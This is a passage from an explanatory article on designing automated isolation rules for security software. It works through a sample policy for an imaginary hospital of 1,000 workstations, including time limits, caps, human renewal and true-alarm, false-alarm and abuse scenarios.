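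Isolation should start at a higher level of suspicion than it ends, for the same reason that routers use two thresholds in damping. Canale's fusion software combines signals into a risk score from 0 to 1 that halves every six hours, and it can raise an alert at 0.7. If isolation started and ended at 0.7, a machine with a score of 0.75 would return after about 36 minutes, and another weak signal could isolate it again. If isolation ended at 0.35 instead, the machine would stay isolated for at least six hours.

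But isolation suppresses evidence, so a falling score doesn't show that a machine is safe. Full release before the time limit should depend on a new finding, such as a clean scan. Slow decay also leads to more false alarms. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, they rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

The company also has to limit repeated isolations, because a ten-minute isolation that the software can repeat freely is in effect permanent, just as India's short orders added up to months without mobile internet in Manipur. After isolating a machine once in a day, the software could be allowed only to restrict it, and a person would have to decide on any further isolation.

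### A complete rule for a hospital

The following rule is an original, untested example for an imaginary hospital. The hospital has 1,000 workstations, including 20 on each of 12 wards (240 in total). Two engineers are on call at night, and each takes 30 minutes on average to respond.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The software may isolate workstations, restrict accounts and block single connections to servers. It may not act on medical devices. |
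| Trigger | A score at which at least nine in ten past alarms were real, plus a second signal, such as contact with a decoy file |
| Clock | Ten minutes for a ward workstation and two hours for an office workstation |
| After the clock runs out | A restricted state for up to 24 hours, which allows patient records and medicine orders but blocks outside addresses and remote control of other machines |
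| Renewal | An engineer can renew isolation for up to 12 hours with a written reason. Anything longer also needs the duty manager's agreement. |
| Notice | The software calls both engineers at once and texts the ward or office. After ten minutes without confirmation, it calls the duty manager. Cancellations go to the same people. |
| Cap in any 24 hours | Two isolated workstations per ward and 30 in the hospital. Beyond that, the software can only restrict, up to 250 workstations. It can restrict at most 20 accounts. |
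| Repeats | One automatic isolation per workstation in any 24 hours |
| Early release | An engineer's decision after a clean scan or a confirmed harmless cause |
| Protected access | Two emergency accounts and one computer that the software can't restrict |

The clock is set at ten minutes because a nurse may have to order medicine within 15. About half the time, it will run out before either engineer responds, so the wards depend heavily on the restricted state. An account goes straight into that state because locking a doctor out completely could delay treatment. The restricted state also expires, but even if the average response took four hours, only about one case in 400 would go 24 hours without a response.

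Suppose the alarm is true. At 3 a.m. a workstation in the finance office starts sending files abroad and opens a decoy. The software isolates the workstation and calls both engineers. One confirms at 3:06 and finds the intruder's program at 3:35. She renews the isolation for 12 hours, and the day shift rebuilds the machine.

If nobody had responded, the workstation would have entered the restricted state at 5 a.m. with the intruder still on it. The restrictions would have stopped him from sending files directly to an outside address, but he might still have been able to read patient records. The hospital should therefore also limit how many records a restricted workstation can open in an hour. A finance workstation may not need access to patient records at all.

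Now suppose the alarm is false. At 2:10 a.m. a faulty update on all 240 ward workstations starts reading every file, including the decoys. The update causes both signals, so the second gives no protection. The software isolates two workstations on each ward, 24 in total, and restricts the other 216. A nurse at an isolated workstation gets a text telling her to check her last order and use another machine. At 2:20 the isolated workstations enter the restricted state, and at 2:45 an engineer identifies the update and releases them all.

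The software fully isolated 24 workstations for 10 minutes, a total of 240 machine-minutes. Without the caps and the short time limit, it would have isolated all 240 workstations for 35 minutes, or 8,400 machine-minutes. With these limits, staff on every ward could order medicine from at least 18 workstations throughout.

In the third case, an intruder who controls one office workstation deliberately sets off the alarm by simulating an attack through 18 staff accounts, including those of all the hospital's ordinary administrators. The software isolates the workstation and restricts the accounts. The doctors among the 18 can still read records and order medicine. The administrators lose their special powers for perhaps half an hour, until an engineer signs in with an emergency account from the protected computer and restores them.

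The same intruder could do more harm if he managed to stage convincing alarms on 30 office workstations. That would exhaust the hospital's isolation cap, and further ward workstations would get only the milder restriction. He could then attack a server, where the software can block individual connections but can't isolate the machine. Stopping him might depend on how quickly an engineer arrived. The hospital accepts this risk because wrongly isolating the records server would affect all 12 wards at once.
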